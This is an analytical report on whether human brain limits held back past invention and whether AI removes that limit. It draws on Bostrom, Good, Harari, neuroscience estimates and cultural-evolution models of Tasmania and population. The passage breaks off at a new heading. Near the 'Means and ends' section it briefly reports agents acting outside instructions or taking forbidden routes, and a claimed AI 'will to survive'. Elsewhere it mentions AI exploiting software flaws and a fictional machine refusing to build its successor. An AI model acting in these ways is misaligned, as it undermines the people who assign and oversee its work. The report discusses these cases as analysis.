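# Whether human cognition limited past technologies, and whether AI removes that limit

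## The argument, step by step

One argument that artificial intelligence (AI) is unlike every earlier technology starts from the fact that human brains, often helped by luck, produced every invention so far. Brains have biological limits, and the argument's proponents believe these limits have held technology back. A machine that can decide and discover for itself would not share them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) made nearly the whole argument in *Superintelligence*, a short answer to the website Edge's question for that year, "What will change everything?" He wrote that every invention and theory had passed through the human intellect, and that brain power was "arguably" the main limit on how fast civilisation developed. He concluded that a superintelligence, a machine far better than the best human brains at every significant kind of thinking, would be the last invention people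 ever needed to make. The mathematician I. J. Good had published the same idea in 1965.

Laid out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. A human brain conceived or recognised every past invention, often with the help of luck.
2. Human brains have fixed biological limits.
3. Those limits set the pace of technology, or how far it could reach.
4. Machines can now take the inventive steps themselves, without those limits.

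The conclusion is that AI ends a pattern as old as technology.

Premises 1 and 4 are enough for that bare conclusion. If only brains invented before and machines invent now, a pattern has ended, though its end might not matter much. Premises 2 and 3 are the reason to expect faster or stranger inventions once brains are no longer the limit. That expectation also requires an unstated assumption that nothing else, such as money, materials or the time an experiment takes, will limit the pace of invention as soon as brains stop doing so.

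Premise 1 includes the word "recognised" because an accident may produce a useful result, but it becomes an invention only when somebody sees the use in it. Hardly anyone disputes this premise as a description of the past. Alexandra George and Toby Walsh, in *Can AI invent?*, a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, took it for granted that innovation had so far come from human effort and ingenuity. Patent law is based on the same assumption. Stephen Thaler, a technology entrepreneur, applied for patents on two inventions and named a neural network (software loosely modelled on brain cells) as the sole inventor. Almost every jurisdiction turned him down, mostly on the ground that an inventor should be a human, according to *Can machines invent things without human help?* (2023), an article from the University of New South Wales. No court had by then tested whether the network had invented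 anything, so the rejections are evidence only about the law.

Bostrom himself wrote that brain power is not an eternal constant, so premise 2 needs a qualification. He listed schooling, better nutrition in infancy, drugs, genetic selection, and outside aids from notepads to spreadsheets as ways to raise it. "Fixed" therefore has to mean that these methods raise the limits without removing them.

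### The steps of an invention

To assess whether machines can invent, this report divides invention into five steps: choosing a problem, proposing a solution, testing it, recognising that a result matters, and keeping and passing on what works. Linda Hall Library's *Inventions* gives William Rosen's summary of a similar sequence by the historian Abbott Payson Usher, which has four steps: awareness of an unmet need, recognition of what existing attempts lack, a sudden insight, and a "critical revision" in which the inventor tests and refines the idea. Usher's sequence ends with the finished invention. The five-step list adds keeping and passing on what works, because an invention that is lost when its maker dies does not advance technology. It also separates testing from recognising that a result matters, because a person can run a test and miss what it showed.

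The stethoscope went through all five, and its inventor left an account. In 1816 René Laennec, chief physician at the Necker Hospital in Paris, saw a young woman with symptoms of heart disease. He learned little from tapping and feeling her chest because of her weight, and he thought it improper to put his ear to the chest of a woman her age. He had come to this problem as much by chance as by choice. He then remembered that someone with an ear to one end of a piece of wood can clearly hear a pin scratching the other. He rolled a quire of paper into a cylinder, put one end over her heart and the other to his ear, and heard the heartbeat better than he ever had with his ear alone.

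Laennec had proposed a solution and tried it within moments. By his own account, which the American physician Austin Flint quoted in *The Life and Labors of Laennec* (1859), he also recognised its wider use from that moment, imagining that the tube might let doctors hear breathing, the voice, and perhaps fluid in the chest. Testing took much longer. He listened to patients in the hospital for two years before he read a memoir to the Academy of Sciences in June 1818. The memoir and his treatise, which came out in 1819, preserved the discovery and passed it on. According to Columbia University Libraries' *Jewels in Her Crown*, the instrument depicted in the treatise was the product of three years of experiment.

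Flint did not attribute the invention to luck. *The History and Evolution of the Stethoscope* notes that two versions of the origin story circulate, and it traces the practice of listening to the chest to an Egyptian papyrus of about 1500 BCE. According to the Claude Moore Health Sciences Library at the University of Virginia, the new step was to put an instrument between ear and patient. Flint thought even the instrument was inessential. He called Laennec's belief that the cylinder intensified sound an error in physics, and thought Laennec could have found all the same signs with his bare ear. Flint admired the set of signs by which a doctor could tell one chest disease from another, which came from the work on the wards. He was addressing medical students at the start of term and had reason to praise hard work, but the dates support his account.

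Both sides of the dispute over AI can cite this case. Paper and wood had been available for centuries, so the missing piece before 1816 seems to have been an idea, as premise 3 requires. But the idea came in a moment, while the observations took two years, and a quicker thinker could not have made the patients fall ill, recover or die any sooner.

Diffusion, the spread of an invention into general use, is a separate matter from the four premises. An English translation of Laennec's treatise appeared in London in 1821. American physicians were studying the method within ten years of the memoir, and in 1832, when Flint attended lectures in Boston, the professor of medicine there never made a hospital visit without a stethoscope. If hospitals, firms and regulators take decades to adopt whatever AI invents, its effects may be slow, but the premises could still all be true.

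### Three senses of "limit"

Human brains could be a limit because of how fast people think, what they can conceive at all, or how many trained minds there are. These correspond to speed, quality and collective superintelligence, three forms that Bostrom described in a later book, also called *Superintelligence* (2014). A defence of premise 3 in one of these senses is not a defence of it in the others.

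*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of *Superintelligence*, lists digital components as ten million times faster than neurons, and the signals between them as about two million times faster. These component speeds do not convert directly into speed of thinking, because a machine may need far more operations than a brain does to reach the same thought.

Evidence about what people can conceive is harder to get, because nobody can list the ideas that humans are unable to have. Bostrom's book argued by analogy that a quality superintelligence would compare to people roughly as people compare to other animals, and could do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. This kind of superintelligence matters for which technologies can be developed, while speed and the number of minds matter for how quickly they are developed.

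The number of trained minds depends on how long training takes and how long the trained person lives. Laennec wrote up nearly four hundred cases as a student, was about thirty-five when he rolled paper into the first stethoscope, and died of tuberculosis at forty-five. Whatever he had not written down or taught was lost. Bostrom pointed out in 2009 that an artificial mind is easy to copy, and each copy can start with everything its predecessors knew. AI could therefore relieve a shortage of trained minds without being cleverer than anyone, because copying one competent machine researcher a million times would add a million researchers.

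But extra minds help only with work that divides into parts. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. A reader of the summary argued that organisation had always been the constraint, claiming that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The reader had not published the data, and others replied that early scientists had taken the easy discoveries.

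### What the machines do

Premise 4 depends on how current AI systems come to be able to do anything. Developers build most of the leading ones from neural networks, layers of simple connected units whose connections vary in strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, describes the main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, much of it text that people have put on the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the network makes mistakes. Later comes reinforcement learning, in which the system makes attempts and the algorithm adjusts it according to how well they score. The score may come from people's preferences or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, from a check that an answer is correct. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards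 a goal it has been given, using tools such as a memory and a web browser. (The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word more loosely when he calls AI an agent and not a tool.)

Pre-training makes a system depend on what people have already written. Reinforcement learning against a correctness check reduces that dependence, because the check rewards any attempt that passes, including one no person has thought of. But someone has to devise the check, and many inventions have no quick one. A program can confirm within seconds that a piece of code runs, but testing a new drug requires giving it to patients.

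Researchers disagree about how many of the five steps machines now take. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) comes close to asserting premise 4. Its central claim is that AI systems, particularly several specialised agents working together, can carry out highly autonomous research, leaving the human scientist little to do beyond defining the objective, prompting and supervising. Even on that account, a person chooses the problem. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives people a larger part. It collects cases in which AI produced things that experts had not expected, including quantum optics experiments that first looked impossible and odd but effective ways to control a fusion reactor. But a system may also reach its target by exploiting a flaw in the research software, and the recognising step, telling such a trick from a breakthrough, still takes a human expert.

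*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes an AI assistant, which supports scientific work under close human direction, from an agentic system, which plans and carries out multi-step research on a computer. An assistant leaves the inventive steps to the person directing it, so premise 4 needs agentic systems. The restriction to computers matters because Laennec spent his two years working with patients in a hospital.

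### Where the opposing views part from it

Opponents of the argument can grant premise 1 and some version of premise 2. They part from it further on, at different places.

Some argue that individual minds were never the limit, because technology grew much more through many people copying, combining and correcting one another's work over generations than through the power of any one brain. This view rejects premise 3, but chiefly in the senses of speed and conception. A shortage of minds, or of contact between them, could still have held technology back. Bostrom also allowed for this, since his ways of raising intelligence include scientific journals, peer review and a larger population.

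People who believe that machines only extend human thought dispute Premise 4. *Making AI Inevitable* (Mark Fisher and John Severini, 2025) quotes one reason, which the economist Daron Acemoglu gave in 2024. He argued that where there is no good information about the desired outcome, a model learns mostly from what humans do in similar circumstances, and so will not do better than humans. This reason does not apply where the outcome can be checked, because reinforcement learning can use the check.

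Others object that thinking is not the scarce input to invention. They reject premise 3 and also the inference from the premises to any speed-up. Even if human thinking once set the pace, they argue, another bottleneck (the slowest necessary step) would then set it, however fast the other steps became.

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, examined the wider debate over whether AI will transform society. They found that it depends largely on beliefs about history and technological change, and much less on technical facts about AI. They call the two sides transformationalists and skeptics. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it is likely. Weak skeptics will make long-run forecasts about technology, but expect it to follow a different curve from the one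 transformationalists predict. Strong skeptics, including Acemoglu and the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can make useful forecasts of this kind.

Everyone in the quarrel, on their account, has to answer three questions, whether openly or by assumption:

- Is a non-biological intelligence possible, and could people tell that they had made one?
- What time frame is appropriate for predictions about technology?
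- Will technology grow exponentially, grow steadily or stagnate?

For the last of these, Fisher and Severini compare how fast innovations and bottlenecks grow. If bottlenecks grow faster, technology stagnates; if both grow at the same rate, progress is steady; if innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier and growth keeps accelerating. The historical record does not show which to expect. Kurzweil sees an exponential curve in it, while the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, sees the middle of an S-curve that will flatten. Modis once fitted an S-curve to internet use and got a ceiling of about 72%. He presented the figure as notional, and use in the United States has since passed 90%.

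Their finding applies best to premise 3. Nobody can rerun history with quicker brains, so a judgement about what held technology back depends on how one reads the record. It applies less well to premise 4, because one can check the logs of a particular discovery to see which steps the machine took. A defender of the argument still needs evidence from earlier technological revolutions to show that human brains slowed them down. This holds even if Brianna Rosen, an Oxford researcher whom Cybernews interviewed for *AI revolution fears grow as Oxford expert challenges hype*, is right that those revolutions are poor guides to the speed and scale of AI, as she may be about the pace to come.

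## The case that AI is the first technology able to invent

The idea that a machine could take over invention dates from the early decades of computing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

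The claim depends on that proviso. If people could not control the machine, they could not count on its inventions to serve them and would still need to invent things themselves, if only for protection. The proviso is also slightly circular, because people could trust the machine's advice on how to control it only if it were already fairly docile.

Much of Good's reasoning follows from his definition, because a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity must beat them at designing machines. The definition does not settle whether anyone can build such a machine, or how long each round of redesign would take. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's forecast that it was more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, which proved wrong. Good was more accurate about the design, since he expected a vast artificial neural network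 that learned from positive and negative reinforcement, which is roughly how developers now make the leading systems.

Good also answered the objection that invention takes imagination that machines lack. He granted that computers in his day were better than people at routine calculation but worse at imagination. But he noticed that many chess ideas that take imagination for an amateur are routine for a master. If invention works the same way, a machine needs only a large enough stock of routines to invent. Chess is a favourable case for this argument because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. Good wrote that the same applied to "other thought processes" but did not say which.

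Half a century later, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell extended the argument to civilisation as a whole. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a 2014 article for The Independent, they wrote that "everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence" and that nobody could predict what people might achieve once AI magnified that intelligence. They added that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain, and they imagined such a technology "out-inventing human researchers".

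The physical point is hard to dispute if inventing is a kind of computation. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* reports that most AI scientists assume it is, since they regard intelligence as a matter of information rather than flesh and blood. The historical point is weaker than it looks, because civilisation is also a product of farmland, metal ores and fuel. Intelligence went into everything, but that does not show that more intelligence would have produced much more. Hawking and his co-authors also described AI both as a source of tools that magnify human intelligence and as a rival to human researchers. Earlier technologies had magnified human intelligence too, so only the rival would be new.

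In 2023 Harari told a London audience that AI was "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself", according to Taylor (2023), in *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat*. He said that atom bombs could not decide anything, and that a human decided to bomb Hiroshima. In the essay that accompanied his book *Nexus*, Harari called AI an agent rather than a tool. He contrasted it with Gutenberg's printing press, which could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it. At Davos in January 2026, he called AI "a knife that can invent new kinds of knives", and new kinds of music, medicine and money as well, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

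Harari's version of the argument includes the brain's limits. He told the London audience that human creativity is "limited by organic biology", and that AI, being nonorganic, can be more creative in certain ways. At Davos he gave the example of a horse that can see its owner hand it over for a few shiny coins but cannot understand money. He said that in ten years people could be equally unable to understand a financial system devised by AIs, though for now they still think better than AI.

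### The brain's limits in figures

A neuron in the mammalian cortex fires only a few times a second on average, according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). Bostrom starts from facts like this about how slow neurons are when he gives digital components a ten-million-fold advantage.

Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, were more interested in the speed of the whole person. They reviewed measurements from the better part of a century and concluded that human behaviour proceeds at about 10 bits a second, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An advanced typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information, which gives:

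2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Finger speed does not seem to limit typists. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it, so the studying and the turning can be timed separately. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at just under 12 bits a second. The review's other estimates range from about 5 bits a second, for memorising strings of binary digits, to between 30 and 50, for recognising objects. The senses gather about a billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister cannot explain this gap, or why people can think about only one thing at a time.

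The figure of 10 bits a second is good evidence that people are slow to read, write, operate equipment and tell colleagues what they have found, but it does not show how quickly they have ideas. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the rate is the amount of uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person removes each second. Researchers have to know the set of possible outcomes to calculate it, which is why Zheng and Meister leave out dancing and dreaming. They do apply the method to thought, through the game of Twenty Questions, but a player in that game picks one of about a million familiar things within a few seconds, whereas an inventor has to come up with something that is not yet on anyone's list.

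Working memory, the number of things a person can keep in mind at once, is another limit. *Artificial Stupidity*, an article on how to give machines human weaknesses, cites the psychologist George Miller's classic estimate of seven items, give or take two. The psychologist Nelson Cowan later argued for about four. Most machines have far more than four parts that affect one another, so an inventor has to group the parts or put them on paper. People have built aircraft this way despite the limit, but they may have missed some designs in which every part depends on all the others.

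A lifetime also limits how much one person can know. Good put the maximum at ten million statements. Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second gives a similar limit. Someone who took in information at that rate for sixteen hours a day over eighty years would end with about two gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. It also takes a long time to learn enough to be useful. Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who interviewed Harari at Davos, said that the human brain develops until about the age of twenty, and a scientist's specialised training mostly comes after that.

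### What digital systems would add

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, discusses what might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system about as capable as a median person at most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. The paper has the most detailed recent list of the advantages of digital over biological intelligence, with six that all grow as computers improve. The last column of the table applies them to invention.

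| Advantage | What a digital system can do | Use to an inventor |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Take in several books within seconds | Check a new idea against everything in print on the subject |
| Processing speed | Use more computing power to think faster, or along more lines at once | Work through more candidate designs in the same time |
| Working memory and memorisation | Hold far more in mind than a person, and memorise large parts of the internet | Keep a whole design in view, and combine findings from fields that no one person has studied |
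| Substrate independence | Move from one computer to another | Continue a project after the original hardware fails, or move it to a faster machine |
| Lossless copying | Run many copies, each with everything the original had learned | Try many approaches at once, without training a new researcher for each |
| Sharing of experience | Pass records of what one copy did to the others, and pool what identical copies learn | Let every copy learn from one copy's failed experiment |

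The first three are partly differences of degree. A person with a search engine and a spreadsheet already has some of the benefit, although Genewein and colleagues expect AI systems to gain disproportionately from faster computers. Brains can't be copied or share experience directly, so these two abilities are probably the strongest part of the case. Copying also helps answer an objection reported by Good. The scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but that for about double the cost one could probably have an ultraintelligent one. A simpler reply is that although the first machine may cost a fortune, a copy needs only a computer to run on, whereas every new scientist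 takes as long to raise as the last. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if computing grew for another decade as it did over the last, developers could run more copies for each one running today than there are people alive.

The benefits in the table have limits. A copy cannot always learn from records of what another copy did, because seeing a decision does not always reveal what caused the result. Identical copies may also make the same mistakes, so a million of them would not bring a million different points of view. And most of the benefits help with proposing solutions and keeping what works, but they help with testing only where the test can run on a computer.

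Genewein and colleagues also report N. Lawrence's argument that the brain's slow communication is a strength. People think much faster than they can speak or write, so they had to build compact models of the world and of one another, with layers of abstraction. A machine that can send and receive everything in full has less need to compress it, and might never form such abstractions. If Lawrence is right, the limit that Zheng and Meister measured could partly explain why people are inventive. However, systems trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, though Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is enough.

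They doubt that AI would stop improving near the human level. But they write that a superintelligence would not be omniscient or omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or build nanobots that reshape matter at will.

### The brain's parallel working

Comparing one neuron with one electronic switch ignores how many neurons a brain uses at once. Good raised this objection himself. He expected computers to reach a billion pulses a second, about a million times the brain's rate, but he also estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too, with millions of units working at once.

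*Artificial Stupidity* cites an estimate by Bostrom that the brain performs at most about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. A processor that did a billion operations a second, one at a time, would need more than three years to do that many. By that comparison the brain is much faster, but the estimate is very uncertain. Another estimate in the same article, based on how much computing a robot needs to detect edges in an image, is a thousand times lower.

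Supporters of the argument have two replies. Today's AI chips carry out many calculations at once, as Good expected, and developers link thousands of them together. Good also thought the brain might perform far more operations than its thinking requires. Single neurons are unreliable, so the brain must repeat some of its work, and a machine with reliable parts could avoid that repetition.

Timing whole tasks is a fairer test, because it accounts for both the number of parts and their speed. By Zheng and Meister's figures, a person reads English at 28 to 45 bits a second, so a book of 100,000 words would take about three to five hours. A current language model takes in several books in seconds, so it is still thousands of times faster, even when all of the brain's neurons are counted as working together. Zheng and Meister suggest that parallel processing helps the brain so little here because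 it mostly serves the senses and the muscles, while the part of the brain that controls behaviour deals with a few bits at a time.

The ten-million-fold figure is not a reliable guide to how much faster machines would invent, because reading is a task that suits them, and taking in a book is different from seeing what is wrong with it. Nobody has a comparable measurement for invention as a whole. Machines still have a large advantage in reading, searching and calculating, which are parts of an inventor's work.

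### Whether AI is the first

Harari's comparisons suit his argument, because neither a printing press nor an atom bomb does anything that looks like deciding. But other old machines do. On many steam engines, a governor kept the speed steady with spinning weights that swung outwards when the engine ran too fast and partly closed the steam valve. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets cold, and an autopilot corrects an aircraft's course. All three act without a person, so that ability cannot be what makes AI the first of its kind.

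The usual reply is that a person wrote the governor's rule. Its designer worked out beforehand what the valve should do at each speed and built that into the levers. With a learned system, developers choose how to train and score it, but nobody writes down what it should do in each situation, and often nobody could. Given a goal, such a system may reach it in a way that none of its makers had thought of.

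This difference is real, but it is older than the systems Harari had in mind. In 1959, Arthur Samuel published his experiments on a computer that learned to play draughts, and Good cited them. Even a program whose rules were all written by a person can search millions of positions and find a move the programmer would never have thought of. AI can therefore fairly be called the first such technology if "AI" means a family of techniques more than sixty years old. The recent change is that one system can take on more kinds of problem.

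Choosing a means that nobody specified also falls far short of inventing. A sheepdog finds its own route around a flock, but nobody calls the route an invention. An invention has to be new, it has to work, and someone has to recognise that it is worth keeping. Harari's examples of a new commentary on the Bible and a new kind of knife are more relevant than his remarks about decisions, because they concern what the machine produces. Establishing whether machines have produced such things requires examining the record of particular discoveries.

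O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, make the narrower claim that no previous technology could autonomously accelerate its own development in the way that a self-improving AI might. They want governments and firms to favour tool-like systems over agents, so they are not making this claim as enthusiasts. The word "autonomously" is essential, because engineers have long used computers to design faster computers. The paper also calls self-improvement "potential", which means that AI may do this but has not yet done so.

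### Means and ends

Harari's knife that decides "whether to cut salad or to commit murder" chooses its own goal, while a system that finds an unexpected way to reach an assigned goal chooses only the means. Present AI agents mostly choose only the means, since a person or a company sets the task. The difference can be hard to see from outside, because a long task requires a system to set itself smaller goals along the way. In 2026 AI developers reported several cases in which agents acted outside their instructions. Cases in which an agent took a forbidden route to the goal it had are evidence about its choice of means. Showing that a system chooses its own goals would require a case in which it dropped the assigned goal for another that nobody gave it. Harari went further at Davos and said that AI agents had shown they could acquire a will to survive, but he did not describe a case.

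The argument about invention does not depend on his being right about this. An engineer whose employer tells her to make a quieter pump is still the inventor if she works out how to do it. Similarly, a machine could take the inventive steps while people kept choosing the problems. Premise 4 would then be true of every step except the first, choosing the problem.

A machine's goals matter more to Good's conclusion that people would never need to invent again, because the machine must be willing to keep inventing for them. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good did not think this problem was insurmountable, and suggested that the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

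## The case that invention never depended on single minds

Good imagined a single machine that could out-think any person, and comparisons of neurons with electronic switches also set one brain against one machine. Researchers who study cultural evolution, the way skills and beliefs change as people pass them on, think this is the wrong comparison because they credit technology to whole populations, not single brains.

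The best-known version of this view comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics. In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), they argued that societies and their social networks act as "collective brains", and that inventions come from these networks rather than from a talented few. They gave three main sources of innovation: lucky accidents, the recombination of existing ideas, and small improvements. They argued that the rate of innovation depends heavily on sociality (how many people there are to learn from, and how well connected they are), on how accurately people copy, and on how much their ideas and methods differ.

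*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, a later paper in the same tradition, compares inventors to neurons. On this view, an invention doesn't depend on a particular inventor, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron. This is true only if somebody else would have made the same invention, so supporters often cite discoveries that several people made at about the same time. Inventors may not need to understand their inventions either. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, students made a wheel roll faster by copying and adjusting one another's designs, without learning why the changes worked.

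"To be an innovator, it's better to be social rather than smart," Muthukrishna said in LSE's *our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016). He and Henrich also think that a collective brain makes its members more inventive, and that this helps explain why IQ scores have risen.

### Henrich's model of Tasmania

Henrich (2004) had already modelled part of this mathematically in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* to explain a puzzle in archaeology. People walked from Australia to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea flooded the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, and one for every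 fifteen 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, there were no bone tools.

The model has N people with different levels of skill at something, such as making nets. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person, but the typical learner falls short by an amount α (alpha), which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. Learners also make different guesses and mistakes, so their results have a spread, β (beta), and a lucky few end up better than the person they copied.

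Henrich assumed that skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The most skilled of N people is then, on average, β × ln N above the average person, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average copy is α − 0.577β below the most skilled person. Subtracting the loss from the lead gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

change in average skill = β(ln N + 0.577) − α

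Each generation is better at the skill than the last if the result is positive, and the skill decays if it is negative. The population needed to keep a skill is therefore e<sup>α/β − 0.577</sup>. The table gives this population for an easy skill and a hard one, with β set at 1 and illustrative values of α.

| Skill | Smallest N that keeps it | Change when N = 4,000 | Change when N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
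| Easy (α = 5) | about 84 | +3.9 | +2.5 |
| Hard (α = 8) | about 1,700 | +0.9 | −0.5 |

When the population falls from 4,000 to 1,000, people keep improving at the easy skill, though more slowly, and start to lose the hard one. Henrich thought this had happened when the sea cut Tasmania off from the mainland. It would explain why Tasmanian stone tools gradually got better while bone tools disappeared. He estimated N at about 1,000 by starting from a figure of 4,000 Tasmanians, excluding children, and assuming that men and women learned different work. But he had no measurements of α or β for any real tool, so the model shows how such a loss could happen, but not how many people it takes to keep making bone tools.

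In this model, a brilliant toolmaker makes little lasting difference. Several people in a small population might reinvent the barbed spear over the centuries, but each time their successors would copy it less and less well until it was lost. The population can come up with the idea but fails at the last of the five steps of invention, which is keeping and passing on what works.

The formula still includes the brain's limits as part of α, because how much a learner loses depends on how well people can work out a skill by watching it. A population of better learners could keep the same tools with fewer people. Henrich assumed that all human groups have the same mental abilities. That assumption is reasonable for explaining differences between human groups, but it can't show that better brains would have made no difference.

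### The critics and the reply

Some archaeologists argued that the Tasmanians gave up tools that were no longer worth the trouble in their climate. Henrich replied by pointing to Tierra del Fuego, which is further south and just as windy. People there hunted seals and birds as the Tasmanians did, but they had bows, nets, harpoons, sewn canoes and bone-tipped arrows that took fourteen steps to make. They also stayed in touch with larger groups to the north.

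In 2006 the anthropologist Dwight Read criticised Henrich's model, using an analysis of foragers' toolkits and a cost-benefit model. Henrich disputed Read's analysis in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* and offered another. He had already argued that their approaches were compatible, since people who can't easily work out the costs and benefits for themselves do well to copy someone successful. Andersson and Read (2016) still argued that Henrich's process could not account for cultural complexity by itself. They likened it to a treadmill, on which people have to keep being creative just to replace what imitation loses.

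The broadest attack came from Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They objected first to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In small societies, children learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where people learned only from parents, or copied whatever was most common, population size had no effect on skill. Henrich had already found that if people copy their parents some of the time and the best person the rest of the time, skills change more slowly but the population needed to keep them is the same. Both results can be correct, so the dispute is over whether people in ancient societies copied the best person often enough for population size to matter.

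They also objected that learners can make up for losing a gifted teacher by practising more, and that Henrich had defined a complex skill as one that is hard to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) had found that population size matters much less if complexity instead means how much the parts of a thing depend on one another.

The evidence from Tasmania is also weaker than it looks. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only type of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians kept making harder things, such as woven baskets. The two sides also disagree about the boats. The critics credit the Tasmanians with seaworthy bark canoes, while Henrich described crude rafts that women towed by swimming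 beside them.

Vaesen and colleagues then reviewed eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Only two found that larger populations had more complex technology. One of these, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), found the effect in 40 farming and herding groups. Collard also co-authored the critique with Vaesen. Of the other six studies, four found that only the riskiness of the environment mattered.

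Defenders of the model replied that the critics had ignored findings that link population size to rates of innovation and to the complexity of languages. They also pointed out that Henrich's N is the number of people who learn from one another, which may be much larger than the group an anthropologist counts. This is a fair defence, but it makes the model harder to test, because defenders can always blame a failed test on the wrong count.

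Tasmania is therefore poor evidence that population size alone drives technology. But the alternative explanations critics suggest do not depend on how clever any one person is either. They are environmental risk, pressure on resources, and specialisation, in which people practise a few skills and rely on others for the rest.

### Combination and population

In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur argued that technology grows as earlier technologies are combined into new ones, which can then become parts of later ones. A jet engine, for example, contains a compressor and a turbine, both of which existed before it. If Arthur is right, even the most gifted engineer of 1700 could not have built a jet engine, because too many of the parts did not exist yet.

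On Arthur's account, existing technology limits what anyone can invent, but the limit loosens as technology accumulates. Ten parts can make 45 pairs, and a hundred can make 4,950. Most pairs are useless, so at some point invention may be limited more by the ability to find the good ones than by the supply of parts. A machine trained on text about every field would have an advantage in that search. Arthur's account is therefore a reason to doubt that cleverer people would have got much further in the distant past, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would today.

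If inventions are combinations, contact between groups should also matter. *Greater than the sum of its parts* models populations that invent separately and then meet, so that their inventions can combine into new ones. In this model, small changes in population size have disproportionately large effects on the number of inventions. They have small effects in Henrich's formula, because population size appears only as a logarithm. The first model measures the number of inventions and Henrich's measures the average level of a skill, but they imply very different answers about what millions of extra minds would add.

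Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, covered a much longer period, from one million BC to 1990. The economist Michael Kremer started from the fact that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. If each person has some chance of having a useful idea, and everyone can use it, a larger population will improve its technology faster. He added Thomas Malthus's assumption that population rises to whatever number the technology of the day can feed. Together these imply that:

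growth rate of population = a constant × population

A population of 200 million should therefore grow at twice the percentage rate of a population of 100 million. Kremer found that the prediction held for most of history.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in such figures because better technology also feeds more people, a difficulty Collins notes in *More people, more ideas*. To address this, Kremer compared regions that the rising sea had separated at the end of the last Ice Age, which Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* describes as his "natural experiment". By 1500 the Old World, which had the most land, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came second, with the cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, followed by mainland Australia and then Tasmania. Flinders Island, of about 680 square kilometres, came last, and its people died out about 4,000 years after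 the sea isolated them.

The order is exactly what Kremer's theory predicts, but it includes only five places. The larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and more varied climates, so population size may not explain the order. The comparison avoids one problem with Henrich's case, because it requires only that the Tasmanians lacked certain tools, not that they once had them and lost them.

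According to Kremer's theory, history did not depend on a few exceptional brains, but the number of brains is the main limit on technology. The second claim is premise 3 in one of its three senses.

### Chollet's inference

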